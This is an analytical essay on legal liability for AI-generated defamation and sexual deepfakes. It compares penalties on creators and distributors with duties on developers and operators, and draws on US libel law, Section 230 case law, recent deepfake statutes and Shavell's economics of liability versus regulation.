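# Liability for Publishing AI-Generated Defamation and Abuse, Compared with Regulating the Software

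## Who could be held responsible, and the two policies in dispute

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video in response to a prompt, and some of its output harms real people. A chatbot can state that a man committed a crime that never happened, complete with a date and the name of a court. An image model can turn an ordinary photograph of a woman into a realistic sexual picture of her. Both kinds of harm predate AI, and courts already have law for them, including libel, privacy, and the offences that cover intimate images and sexual images of children. The policy dispute is over who should be held responsible. One side holds that it is enough to pursue the people who make and spread the material, once legislatures have closed some gaps in the law. The other holds that the companies supplying the software must have duties too, because the people who make and spread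 the material are too many and too hard to find.

### From the model to the victim

In a hypothetical case, a customer asks a chatbot whether a plumber is trustworthy, and it falsely answers that he was convicted of burglary in 2016. She posts a screenshot in a neighbourhood group on a social network, and two neighbours pass it on. The organisation that trained the model is the developer. The company that offers the chatbot to the public is the tool operator, and is often also the developer. The customer is the creator because her prompt led the model to produce the text, even though she meant no harm and did not know the conviction was invented. The neighbours are distributors, people who pass on harmful material that someone else made, and the social network is the host platform.

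In the second example, a real case from October 2023, more than 30 girls at a New Jersey high school learned that male classmates had made sexual deepfakes of them (Miotti and Wasil, 2024, *Combatting deepfakes*). A deepfake is a synthetic image, recording or video that passes for a real person, and an intimate deepfake is a nude or sexual one made without that person's consent. In such a case, the boy who uploads the photograph is the creator, and he also becomes a distributor once he sends the result to a group chat. The tool operator may run a general image service or a nudification tool, which exists to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. According to press reports that Miotti and Wasil cite, the New Jersey girls did not know which boys had made the pictures, whether copies survived, or what the school had done about it.

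One company can fill most of these roles at once. From late December 2025 Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, answered users' requests to undress people in photographs, and the Grok account itself posted thousands of such images an hour, as Unger (2026) describes in *Grok produces sexualized photos of women and minors for users on X*. Musk responded that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, Talking Points Memo's *Will Musk's Grok Be Held Accountable* reports. Scott Shapiro, a law professor at Yale, agreed in The Politic's *Undressed by Algorithm* that the user can be liable, but said "the question is whether the company can be."

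How much a company could have done depends on how it supplies the model. A hosted model runs on the operator's servers, so the operator can refuse requests, keep logs and cut off abusive users. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on a private machine, where the developer can't see what happens or take the model back.

### What a libel claim needs

Libel is defamation in writing or another lasting form, and to win in an American court the plumber must prove four things. The first is a false statement of fact about him. A judge can check whether a court convicted him of burglary, whereas "the worst plumber in town" is an opinion. The second is publication, which in libel law means only that the statement reached at least one person other than its subject. If the plumber had typed in his own name and read the answer alone, it would not have been published. The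 third is fault, which for a private plaintiff generally means at least carelessness. Since the Supreme Court's 1964 decision in New York Times v. Sullivan, public officials have had to show actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and later rulings extended this requirement to public figures. The fourth is damage to his reputation, although courts in many states will presume it when the false accusation is of a serious crime.

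Fault is the difficult element to prove when software wrote the sentence. A model has no beliefs about the plumber, so he has to show that a person or company was at fault. That could be a developer that released a model it knew invented convictions, an operator that ignored his complaint, or the customer who posted the sentence without checking it.

Repeating a libel is itself libel. The neighbours cannot defend themselves by showing that the chatbot wrote the accusation, because the accusation they passed on is still false. How strictly the law treats someone who repeats another's words depends on that person's role. A newspaper that prints a defamatory letter from a reader is as liable as the letter's author, because its editors chose the letter and could have checked it. Lawyers call this publisher liability. A bookshop cannot read everything on its shelves, so it is liable only if it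 knew or had reason to know that a book contained the libel. This is distributor liability, and on the old principles a social network looks much more like the bookshop than the newspaper. A complaint from the plumber would then have mattered, because the network could no longer have claimed ignorance.

In the United States, Section 230, a statute enacted in 1996, has displaced most of that reasoning online. It bars courts from treating an online service or its users as the publisher of content that someone else provided, and courts have read it to bar distributor liability as well. Because it covers users, it can also protect the neighbours who merely shared the content. The original author can still be held liable, and American courts are still working out whether a company counts as an author when its model composes the words or the picture.

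### Where libel runs out

A fake nude may not make a false statement about the person it shows, which is the first element of libel. If the classmate captions the picture "AI, obviously", no viewer comes away with a false belief about the girl. American law also protects parody, under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in Hustler Magazine v. Falwell. But Miotti and Wasil point out that many websites that distribute such material openly label it as synthetic, and that a woman may feel the same shame and distress with or without the disclaimer.

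Victims have to rely on other laws, and each has gaps. Privacy law and the right of publicity (a person's control over how others use their identity) vary by state. Some states recognise neither, some protect only public figures, and many allow a suit only where the misuse was commercial, which rules out suing a boy who shares a picture for free. Ball (2024) lists these gaps in *The Deepfake Challenge*. Criminal law on intimate images is more widespread. South Carolina became the fiftieth state with such an offence in 2025, but Harvard Gazette's *How AI deepfakes have skirted revenge porn laws* (2026) describes the legal position of AI-made images, and who answers for them, as still unclear. The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to distribute intimate images without consent, including deepfakes, and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours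 of a victim's request. Where the person depicted is a child, the law on child sexual abuse material also covers creating and possessing the images, but Miotti and Wasil thought it uncertain in early 2024 whether prosecutors would apply it to the New Jersey pictures.

The DEFIANCE Act, a bill in Congress that would let victims sue, addresses the problem of labels by defining a sexual "digital forgery" to include a picture whether or not it carries a disclaimer.

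### Penalties for those who spread it

*The Deepfake Challenge* (October 2024), by Dean W. Ball, makes the fullest case for the first policy. Ball was then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented institute at George Mason University. State legislators had introduced more than 300 deepfake bills that year, and he sorted such laws into two approaches. Ex ante laws put requirements on developers, platforms and related firms to stop deceptive material from circulating. Post hoc laws make users liable, in civil or criminal courts, for spreading certain kinds of it. Ball favoured a narrow post hoc law that would make it an offence to distribute a digital replica of another person with malicious or deceptive intent. Making one would stay legal, because he thought a ban on creation could cover too much. Toolmakers would have no obligations, and platforms would keep a safe harbour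 (protection from liability) if they took material down on request within a reasonable time, for which he suggested ten business days.

Ball's reasons are mostly practical. Post hoc laws are easier to enforce, because a court deals with a harm that a victim can demonstrate, and they are less likely to freeze a technology in its present form. His main example of the opposite approach is AB 3211, a failed California bill that would have required every AI-generated item to carry a watermark (a hidden, machine-readable signal) that was "difficult to remove", a phrase it did not define. He explains that nobody could really have complied, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can delete the code that adds the watermark, editing can destroy it, and a screenshot discards any data the file carried about its origin. He adds that the paperwork would have fallen on open-source projects that individual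 graduate students maintain.

This argument is strong against compulsory watermarks but weaker against duties on software in general. Miotti and Wasil, who want such duties, also think robust watermarking is impossible. They want companies to make their tools refuse the request, and Ball notes that many generators already have filters to stop users from making deepfakes of specific people. So the technical disagreement is narrower than it looks, at least for hosted models.

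The malice test also leaves gaps. Under Ball's scheme, a boy who makes the pictures and keeps them commits no offence, a boy who shares them can say he was joking, and the operator of the nudification tool would not be held responsible. After the Grok episode, the Harvard law professor Noah Feldman proposed a much broader rule. He argues in *Grok Fakes Are Digital Assault. Make Them a Crime* (2026) that it should be illegal to use anyone's photograph to create a fake image meant to depict that person. Read literally, this would ban many harmless images, such as those on birthday cards, which is roughly the overreach that worried Ball.

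### Duties along the supply chain

*Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), an open letter published on 21 February 2024, set out the rival policy. Its lead author was Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, was among the signers, as Reuters reported in *'AI godfather', others urge more deepfake regulation in open letter* (2024). More than 300 people had signed at publication, and the total later reached 1,655. According to the organisers' release, PR Newswire's *More Than 300 International Experts Release Open Letter* (2024), the letter calls on governments to criminalise all deepfake child pornography, including pictures of fictional children, and to punish anyone who knowingly creates harmful deepfakes or helps to spread them. It also calls for laws that require those who develop and supply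 the software to prevent it from making such material, and that hold them liable if their safeguards are too easy to get around.

The signers want everything Ball wants, including liability for distributors, but they think this is not enough. Miotti and Wasil, writing for the campaign group Control AI, argue that enforcement is easiest against developers, because there are only a handful of them and billions of potential creators. They would make developers liable for negligence unless they had trained their models not to produce deepfakes, shown that users could not easily undo the training, and kept illegal material out of the training data. Operators and firms that rent out computing power would have to monitor use and shut out abusers, much as banks must check their customers to prevent money laundering. In the New Jersey case, the remedy would no longer depend on a school or police department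 working out which boys were responsible.

The difficulty with this plan is open-weight models. Miotti and Wasil concede that nobody can withdraw software once users have downloaded it, and their plan assumes that people would use the technology only through interfaces the operator controls. For image models that can make deepfakes, this comes close to a ban on open release. Their replies to objections cover free speech, watermarks and existing law, but not what researchers and small developers would lose. The plan also would not help the plumber, because the letter's definition of a deepfake covers voices, images and videos, but not an invented conviction in plain text.

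In *Amending Deepfake Legislative Proposals* (2024), the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, turned the idea into amendments to bills then before Congress. It would amend a bill on intimate images to add a right to sue the developer or provider of the AI system that made the picture, if the company "intentionally or negligently failed to implement reasonable measures" against such use. The NO AI FRAUD Act, another of the bills, would impose liability for supplying a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to copy identifiable people, and Tennessee had enacted a similar phrase in its ELVIS Act. Ball objected that no one can say what the primary purpose of a general model is, and concluded that the law should leave toolmakers alone. The institute saw the same weakness but wanted to replace the phrase with wording that covers any tool that can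 make such copies "without extraordinary effort". That would reach most capable image and voice generators, and the amended clause contains no exception for a company that took reasonable care.

### How the positions have moved

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, repeated the demand that October in a statement published in *US House of Representatives call for legal liability on Deepfakes* (Cumming, 2024). He said that developers should have to show what steps they had taken and that victims should be able to sue. Control AI has since focused most of its campaigning on superintelligent AI.

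Ball changed his position more than his opponents did. In early 2025, he argued in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that Section 230 covers what third parties post on a website but doesn't protect software itself, so ordinary tort law (the law of civil wrongs, including libel) probably applied to AI companies already. In that essay, *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he describes an AI sales agent that defames a rival business and asks whether anyone is to blame if the user is not and the developer is immune. At the time, Ball preferred a system of contracts between AI companies and their customers, in exchange for a shield against tort claims. One reader replied that this missed the central case, an injured outsider who has no contract with the developer. The plumber and the schoolgirl are both in that position. Ball had suggested that the contracts could include money for third parties,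 but outsiders would have had no say in the terms.

By August 2025 Ball had changed his mind about the courts. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long exchanges with ChatGPT had sued its maker, OpenAI, and Ball wrote in *For All Issues So Triable* that he found it hard to see the suit as anything but the tort system working as designed. That autumn, in *Be It Enacted*, he proposed that Congress leave the common law, which judges make case by case, in force against AI companies and bar the states for three years from passing certain AI-specific laws, including disclosure mandates. He still opposes prescriptive rules on how developers build their models, but he has dropped the 2024 paper's central claim that only the person who spread the material should be liable.

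*Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) argues for developer liability because suits against users fail. Users are hard to identify and, even when a victim finds them, usually judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay what a court awards. The paper would treat an image generator as a product and the lack of basic safeguards as a design defect, so that a company which lets anyone make sexual deepfakes of identifiable people, easily and without trace, would owe the victim compensation and perhaps its profits. It describes the idea as one that scholars and policymakers had overlooked, which somewhat overstates its novelty, given what campaigners were asking of Congress in 2024. Its new claim is that judges could impose this liability under existing product liability doctrine.

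In Congress, the bargaining has become tied to whether the states or the federal government should regulate AI. In June 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn was reportedly negotiating with the White House to trade federal pre-emption of state AI laws for progress on several bills, including the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a property right in their own likeness. In *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026), the technology think tank ITIF urged legislators to take up the issues separately.

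## What economic theory says about replacing regulation with liability

Long before generative AI existed, economists studied the two weaknesses that Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues see in suits against users, anonymity and poverty. They were asking when the law should let people act as they choose and make them pay for the harm, and when it should tell them in advance how to behave. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set the terms of that debate. His *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identified four factors that decide between the two approaches: who knows more about the risk, whether the person who does the harm can pay for it, whether that person may escape a suit, and what each system costs to run. These factors apply differently to creators, distributors, tool operators and developers.

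### Four factors and four kinds of defendant

The mathematical version of the argument, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), assumes that each party knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only how such harms vary across the population. The regulator therefore has to set one standard for everyone, which is too strict for the safer parties and too lax for the dangerous ones. Liability avoids this because each party weighs its own risk. One of Shavell's examples is a man cutting down a tree beside his neighbour's garage, where no agency would know anything useful about the tree.

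By this test, the creator of an intimate deepfake is a good person to hold liable. The schoolboy knows whose photograph he uploaded and that she did not consent, whereas neither a regulator nor a filter can tell from a picture whether its subject consented. In the plumber's case, by contrast, the customer doesn't know that the chatbot invented the conviction. The operator doesn't know about this plumber either, but it can test how often its chatbot invents criminal records and count complaints. Among distributors, a classmate who gets the picture directly from the boy knows that it is fake, but a stranger who receives it several shares later may not. Developers know what went into the training data and what their own tests found, but they learn little about how people use a model once its parameters are public.

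In Shavell's model, the regulator's ignorance matters less when everyone's potential harm is about the same, because a uniform standard then does little damage. Nearly everything a nudification tool produces is harmful, so a flat prohibition blocks almost no harmless use. A general image model handles many harmless requests alongside the harmful ones, so a single rule will be too strict or too lax for many of them.

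Damages deter only people who have something to lose. A $10 million judgment deters a teenager with a few thousand dollars no more than a $100,000 one does, and the same is true of most of the classmates who forward the picture. Tool operators range from very large companies to nudification sites that own little more than a web address. Shavell warned that even a large firm may be able to do more harm than it could pay for. A firm with $2 million can pay one victim $100,000, but if its tool has produced a thousand such pictures, the money runs out after the twentieth victim and the firm becomes judgment-proof too. The biggest developers could pay almost anything a court awarded, but a graduate student who releases an open-weight model could not.

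A defendant who expects never to be sued has no more reason to be careful than one who can't pay. Creators can work in private and under false names, and many victims never learn who made the material. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues point out that distributors are easier to trace because sharing leaves witnesses. In the United States, though, Section 230 may protect even a distributor who has been identified. An ordinary software company is easy to find, but the operator of a nudification site may hide abroad. The developer of an open-weight model is often well known, but a picture made on a private computer may contain nothing that identifies the model used. Shavell saw the same difficulty with industrial pollution, where a cancer patient can't show whose chemicals caused the disease.

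The last factor, administrative cost, usually favours liability. Courts act only after harm has occurred, whereas a regulator has to write rules and inspect firms whether or not anyone is hurt. This is a good reason not to license every chatbot to prevent an occasional libel, but a weaker one where the harm is frequent. Each creator and each distributor needs a separate investigation, so one picture shared around a school might mean thirty defendants. A rule for operators covers all their users at once, and a rule for developers may cover several operators.

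### Why Shavell would use both

Shavell thought that a society could use both regulation and liability. In his numerical example, each party could cause harm of between $10,000 and $100,000, and spending on care makes an accident less likely. If the regulator acts alone, the best it can do is require everyone to spend $86.12. Suppose that parties have assets of $80,000 and that victims sue 90% of the time. Liability alone then does better than regulation alone, but the two together do better still, with the required spending cut to $70. The standard can be lower because the threat of damages makes all but the least dangerous parties spend more than it requires. If assets fall to $60,000 and the chance of a suit to 50%, the threat is too weak to make anyone exceed the standard, so the regulator should require $86.12 again and liability adds nothing.

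A school-age creator is far beyond that point, because their assets are a small fraction of the harm and they are unlikely to be sued. But the result does not carry over directly, because liability and regulation fall on the same party in Shavell's model, while the two AI policies fall on different parties. The model applies most directly to tool operators, who could face a safety standard, damages, or both. Under the model, a solvent company that some victims will sue should face both.

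The model also assumes that nobody can operate without meeting the standard. Shavell remarked that patchy enforcement would not essentially change the analysis, which is reasonable for companies with domestic offices. An operator abroad that ignores the regulator will probably ignore the court too, so neither regulation nor liability has much effect on it.

### When damages deter a creator

Shavell's parties do harm through carelessness, whereas a person who makes an intimate deepfake does it on purpose. The sum therefore needs a term for what the creator gets out of it. Let b be the value of the act to the creator in dollars, D the harm to the victim, W the creator's wealth, and q the chance that the victim finds the creator and wins in court. A court cannot collect more than the creator has, so the expected liability is q × min(D, W), where min(D, W) means the smaller of the two amounts.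 Damages deter the creator only if

q × min(D, W) > b.

Suppose, for illustration, that an act causes $100,000 of harm and gives its creator, who has $5,000 in wealth, a benefit they value at $1,000. If q, the probability that the creator loses in court, is 0.1, the expected liability is 0.1 × $5,000, or $500, so the creator still gains from the act. Raising the award to $200,000 would change nothing, because the creator could still pay only $5,000. The textbook remedy when wrongdoers often escape liability is to multiply damages by 1/q, so that the one in ten who loses in court pays for all ten. Here that would mean an award of $1 million, which the creator could not pay either. Since larger awards have no effect, liability would deter this creator only if q rose above 0.2.

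This may underestimate W. A judgment against a young man can be collected from his later earnings, and American bankruptcy law generally does not cancel debts for wilful and malicious injury. If a court could eventually collect $50,000 from him, a q above 0.02 would be enough. But somebody has to sue him first, and few lawyers who work for a share of the award will take a case that might pay out slowly over ten years. A defendant's poverty therefore lowers q as well as W.

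People also differ in how much they benefit. At q = 0.1, an expected loss of $500 already deters anyone who values the picture at less than that, which may include a boy who does it for a bet. It doesn't deter someone with a grudge or someone who sells the pictures.

Prison changes the sum because people without money still have time to lose. Let J be the amount that the creator would pay to avoid the sentence, and r the chance of a conviction. The condition becomes

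q × min(D, W) + r × J > b.

If the creator would pay $50,000 to stay out of prison, and q is still 0.1, a conviction rate just above 1% is enough to deter them. This is the strongest economic argument for the Take It Down Act and similar criminal laws. Police can also demand records that a private plaintiff would have to fight for, and the victim does not pay for the case.

The formula, however, overstates prison's advantages in some ways. Prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so r will be lower than q on the same evidence. Courts rarely imprison a fifteen-year-old for a first offence, so J is small for the creators in the school cases, and r is close to zero for creators in uncooperative countries. Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of punishment affects people's behaviour more than its length, but the formula treats doubling r and doubling J as equivalent.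 Prison also costs the public money and, unlike damages, does not compensate the victim. Economists therefore tend to reserve it for offenders whom money penalties cannot deter, a group that includes many creators.

### What a filter prevents

The same invented figures give a value for a rule on the software. Suppose people make 1,000 such images a year with one tool, each causing $100,000 of harm, or $100 million in total. A filter that stops 80% of them prevents $80 million of harm if the blocked users give up. If 90% of those users make the image with another tool instead, the filter prevents only 80 images, or $8 million of harm. The net benefit of the rule is the harm prevented minus the cost of building and running the filter and the value of the lawful uses it blocks by mistake.

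The result depends heavily on how many blocked users move to another operator. If only 20% moved, the filter would prevent $64 million of harm. The same filter may therefore achieve little if only one well-known operator has to use it, but a lot if every operator that a casual user can find has to use it. The share of users who move has to be measured, because it can't be derived from theory.

A filter can also help without stopping anyone outright. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues use the idea of friction, a small obstacle that makes an unwanted act more trouble than it is worth. Suppose that finding and learning to use another tool takes $300 worth of the creator's time and effort, which cuts the benefit from $1,000 to $700. At q = 0.15, the expected liability is $750, which is less than the original benefit but more than the reduced one, so the creator gives up. Neither measure would have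 worked alone. A weak threat of liability and an imperfect filter can therefore be worth more together than their separate records suggest.

### Gatekeepers and the cheapest cost avoider

Lawyers call putting duties on somebody other than the wrongdoer gatekeeper liability. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main perpetrators or beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it. The standard examples are accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire illegal immigrants. A gatekeeper can stop the misconduct by refusing to cooperate, as when an accountant declines to sign false accounts.

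Kraakman thought gatekeeper liability works only under certain conditions. Penalties on the wrongdoers must be inadequate, and the gatekeepers must lack sufficient reasons of their own to step in. The gatekeepers must also be able to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever alternatives the market offers wrongdoers, and the law must be able to make them do so at a reasonable cost.

The arithmetic above suggests that intimate deepfakes meet the condition about penalties. Private incentives are mixed, since a company with a famous brand loses business over a scandal, while a nudification site profits from the abuse and is hardly a gatekeeper. Reliability is the weak point, because liability prevents little abuse if users can bypass the gatekeeper. Cost depends on the kind of harm. An operator can fairly cheaply refuse to undress an uploaded photograph, but it can't check every sentence its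 chatbot writes about people.

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues defend developer liability with a related idea, the cheapest cost avoider, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made famous in 1970. It places the loss on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. They argue that users have little control over AI tools, that teaching every user about safety would be an endless task, and that the companies can simply change the product.

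If liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, it should fall on the schoolboy who made the picture, because not making it would have cost nothing, less than any engineering fix. But the threat of liability doesn't deter him, because he is poor, anonymous or young. The case for holding the company liable is therefore that it pays attention to court rulings and has money to lose. This is a good reason, but it applies far more to established operators than to small or hidden ones.

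Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show in *Least-Cost Avoidance* that when either of two parties could prevent an accident, the best policy is not necessarily to hold liable the one who could do so more cheaply. With deepfakes, an operator, a host platform and a distributor can each stop a picture from spreading, and each may be tempted to leave the job to the others.

### Treating the generator as a defective product

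In the *North Carolina Law Review* article, Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues turn the economic argument into a legal claim. American product liability law recognises design defects, where a product is dangerous even though it was made exactly as planned. Courts commonly use a risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if it lacks a safety measure that would have been worth its cost.

On this view, a sound design for a generator that can make sexual images has two features. First, the operator can trace a sexual deepfake to the account that made it, through a watermark, a log or compulsory registration. Synthesia, a company that makes AI video, already keeps a record of every video its customers produce. Second, the tool does not put identifiable people into sexual images. One way to do this is to accept only written prompts for sexual content and refuse uploaded photographs. That would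 protect a schoolgirl whose face was not in the training data better than a film star whose face was. A company that took these steps would not be liable even if a user got round them and hurt someone. On the same view, there is no reason to demand either feature for a request such as an armchair in the shape of an avocado.

Traceability matters most for its effect on deterrence. If it raised q from 0.1 to 0.25, the expected liability in the example would rise from $500 to $1,250, and the creator would stop. The paper calls suits against users an exercise in futility, but its own remedy would make those suits more useful, and it accepts that the remedy could support legal sanctions as well as social ones. The two policies therefore conflict less here than supporters of either tend to acknowledge.

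Product liability claims over AI software face considerable legal obstacles. The leading American summary of product liability law defines a product as tangible property, which software is not, although in 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed a claim that treated Character.AI's chatbot app as a product. The European Union's product liability directive includes software. A company will also argue that the user's act breaks the causal chain between its design and the injury. One answer is that someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is liable even though a child pulls the trigger. Many courts also refuse product liability damages for emotional harm without physical injury, and most of the harm from a fake nude is emotional. One response is that courts imposed this limit to avoid an unmanageable number of plaintiffs, whereas only the person depicted in a fake nude can sue over it.

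They suggest that if damages are hard to calculate, the victim could claim the company's gains instead. The claim might cover only what the company saved by leaving out the safeguards, or all its profits from the unsafe product. Awarding all the profits would be very harsh on a general image service that had thousands of lawful customers for every abuser, and a court would probably prefer to award only the savings.

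The paper presents the scheme as a stopgap until legislators act. It predicts that the extra effort will put off the vast majority of casual users, which is plausible for bored teenagers, but it doesn't measure the effect. Its safeguards also don't help the plumber, because neither a ban on uploaded photographs nor a watermark corrects a false sentence.

### The case against reaching the tool

An operator who pays for the harm from a tool but collects only part of its benefits will refuse too many requests. Suppose that an operator earns five cents from a request for an anatomical drawing, that the drawing is worth $3 to the student who asked for it, and that there is one chance in 100,000 that the output will lead to a $100,000 award. The expected award is $1, so society gains if the operator answers, but the operator loses 95 cents on average. The operator would refuse artists, sex educators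 and satirists for the same reason. A negligence rule, under which an operator with reasonable safeguards owes nothing, reduces the problem but does not remove it, because an operator that cannot predict what a court will call reasonable still has a reason to be overly cautious.

American copyright law has dealt with tools that have both good and bad uses. In Sony v. Universal City Studios (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because owners used it to copy broadcasts. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It held that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable for buyers' infringements if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", and that recording a programme to watch it later was one such use. The same reasoning would protect the seller of a general image model, but not the seller of a tool that only makes fake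 nude images of people.

The Court qualified this in MGM v. Grokster (2005), which concerned file-sharing software that people used mostly to copy music and films. The justices held unanimously that a company is liable if it distributes a product in order to promote infringement. The defendants had courted former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that the courts had shut down. They had also not tried to develop filters, and they earned more from advertising as copying increased. But the Court added that failure to filter would not be enough without other evidence of intent. Under Grokster, an operator that advertises its software as a way to undress classmates in photos would lose, but one that merely neglects to prevent this use might win. Campaigners for software duties most want to reach the second kind of operator.

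The analogy is imperfect, and it favours open-weight developers more than operators of hosted models. Sony had no contact with Betamax owners after the sale, so it could not have stopped a particular recording, whereas the operator of a hosted model can refuse a particular request. The copyright cases also concern one party's liability for another's wrong, whereas a design-defect claim concerns the company's own product. A company can be liable for a defective design even if most uses of the product are lawful. Still, one concern from the Sony case applies here too, that a rule against bad uses of a tool can also prevent good ones.

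*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) starts from the fact that courts make mistakes. These mistakes make lawsuits unpredictable, and the risk discourages firms from entering a market or trying anything new, even when their work would do more good than harm. The paper proposes a safety standard set in advance. Firms that meet it would be fully exempt from liability in some situations and pay a reduced penalty in others. A clear rule may be better for small developers than the case-by-case liability that opponents of regulation often prefer, because a bad verdict that a large company could absorb might end a three-person project.

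Shavell noted that compliance with regulation does not generally shield a defendant from suit, and his model depends on this. The regulatory standard in his model can be low because liability leads the more dangerous parties to take more care than it requires. If compliance ended all liability, an operator who knows that its users are unusually abusive would have no reason to do more than the minimum. Reducing damages for those who comply would preserve some incentive to do more.

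For open-weight models, Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues suggest that the law could excuse the original developer and hold liable whoever removes the safeguards, or could require the developer only to release the model under a licence that forbids removing them. They add that altering the code takes some skill, which is itself a form of friction. These proposals would spare the graduate student but protect victims much less. Whoever removes the safeguards may be as poor and anonymous as any creator, and one such person can package the altered model for people with no skill. In Kraakman's terms, the developer of an open-weight model can act as a gatekeeper only until it releases the model.

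## Court rulings on Section 230 and content made by a model

In the United States, Section 230 limits any plan to hold people liable for spreading fakes, because it protects many of them. AI companies may argue that it protects them too. By December 2026, no American court appeared to have decided squarely whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's invented statement or a generated picture.

### How the statute works

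Section 230's protection applies only when three conditions hold. The defendant must be a provider or user of an "interactive computer service", which includes websites, apps and social networks. The lawsuit must treat the defendant as the "publisher or speaker" of some information. That information must come from "another information content provider", which Congress defined as any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online.

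If a reader calls a plumber a burglar in the comments on a newspaper's website, only the reader is liable, because the newspaper did not provide the information. Section 230 does not protect the newspaper for letters in its print edition or for articles by its own staff. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a website that helps write a comment can be liable along with the reader.

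Some claims fall outside Section 230 because they concern what a company did rather than what it published. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), the parents of young men who died in a high-speed car crash sued the maker of Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed. A federal appeals court let the case proceed because the parents' claim was about the product's design. The design-defect suits that Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues propose could rely on the same reasoning, regardless of who counts as the author of the picture.

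### Why Congress passed it

Two rulings from the early years of online services had left a company safer from libel suits if it ignored its users' posts than if it moderated them. In Cubby v. CompuServe (1991), a competitor complained that an electronic newsletter available through CompuServe had libelled it. CompuServe did not review the newsletter before it appeared, and a federal judge in New York treated the company like a bookshop, which is not liable for a libel it had no reason to know about. In Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy (1995), an anonymous user of Prodigy's finance board accused a brokerage firm of fraud. Prodigy advertised itself as a family service, screened posts for offensive language and had volunteers who could delete messages. A New York state judge held that this control made it a publisher, which could be liable for what its users posted.

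Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden drafted Section 230 to remove that penalty. A companion provision protects services that in good faith remove material they consider objectionable.

In Zeran v. America Online (1997), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 overrides the bookshop rule, even though the text mentions publishers but not distributors. Someone had posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, with Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran had nothing to do with them, but at one point he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He complained to AOL, and more advertisements appeared. The court treated distributor liability as a kind of publisher liability, which Congress had barred. It reasoned that if a complaint were enough to create liability, a service would have to investigate each one or, more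 easily, delete whatever anyone complained about.

Other courts have followed Zeran, so victims have little leverage over a host platform. The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona (2025) dismissed a man's claims against X over anonymous posts that called him a convicted felon, although he had repeatedly asked the company to remove them. The plumber would be in much the same position with the social network.

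### When a website becomes an author

The leading test of whether a website loses Section 230 immunity comes from Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008). The site matched people looking for somewhere to live. It required them to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to choose the kinds of people they would live with. The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, sitting en banc, held that the site had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory answers because it required them. The site kept its immunity for an open comments box, where users wrote whatever they liked. Under this test, a service loses immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, but not if it only improves the spelling or layout.

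Judges have applied the test generously to ordinary websites. In Kimzey v. Yelp (2016), a locksmith argued that Yelp had created a bad review by turning it into a star rating, and lost because the rating only reflected the reviewer's own score. In People v. Bollaert (2016), a California appeals court denied the defence to the operator of a site that invited people to post nude pictures of others, because he had required each uploader to supply the victim's name, location and other personal details. The same reasoning could deny the defence to any host platform or tool operator that designs its service around abuse.

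### Immunity for people who repost

The leading case on users who repost others' content is Barrett v. Rosenthal (2006). Ilena Rosenthal, who ran a women's health group, had posted someone else's article accusing a doctor of stalking to online newsgroups. The California Supreme Court held that she was immune under Section 230 even though she had chosen to post it. The judges acknowledged that the result was troubling but said changing it was up to Congress.

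This immunity does not cover a neighbour who adds "he robbed my aunt too", because he is the author of those words. In Batzel v. Smith (2003), which concerned a man who forwarded an email to a mailing list, a federal appeals court also required that a reasonable person in his position would have thought the writer meant the email for the internet. The immunity does not apply to someone who hands round printed copies.

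When a chatbot invents a libel, a policy of suing only those who publish it may leave an American victim with nobody to sue. If the operator is the content provider of the false sentence about the plumber, the customer who posted a screenshot passed on information provided by another and can claim the same immunity as Rosenthal. The plumber could reply that her prompt made her responsible "in part", or that the answer was not meant for the internet. If a court treated her as the only provider, the operator would be immune and the plumber could sue her, but he would struggle to prove that she was at fault because she asked an innocent question. The neighbours are protected either way.

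A schoolboy who makes a fake nude is responsible for creating it, so he cannot use Section 230 as a defence. A classmate who forwards it online can raise Section 230 against a privacy claim under state law.

### The exceptions

A law that makes distributors liable therefore has to fit an existing exception or create a new one. There are four main exceptions.

Section 230 does not bar federal criminal prosecutions, so prosecutors can use the Take It Down Act against people who only share an intimate deepfake. It has no general exemption for state criminal law. Ball proposes making it an offence to distribute a replica with malicious intent. If Congress enacted this, it would cover people who repost a replica, but if a state did, anyone who had not made the replica could raise a Section 230 defence.

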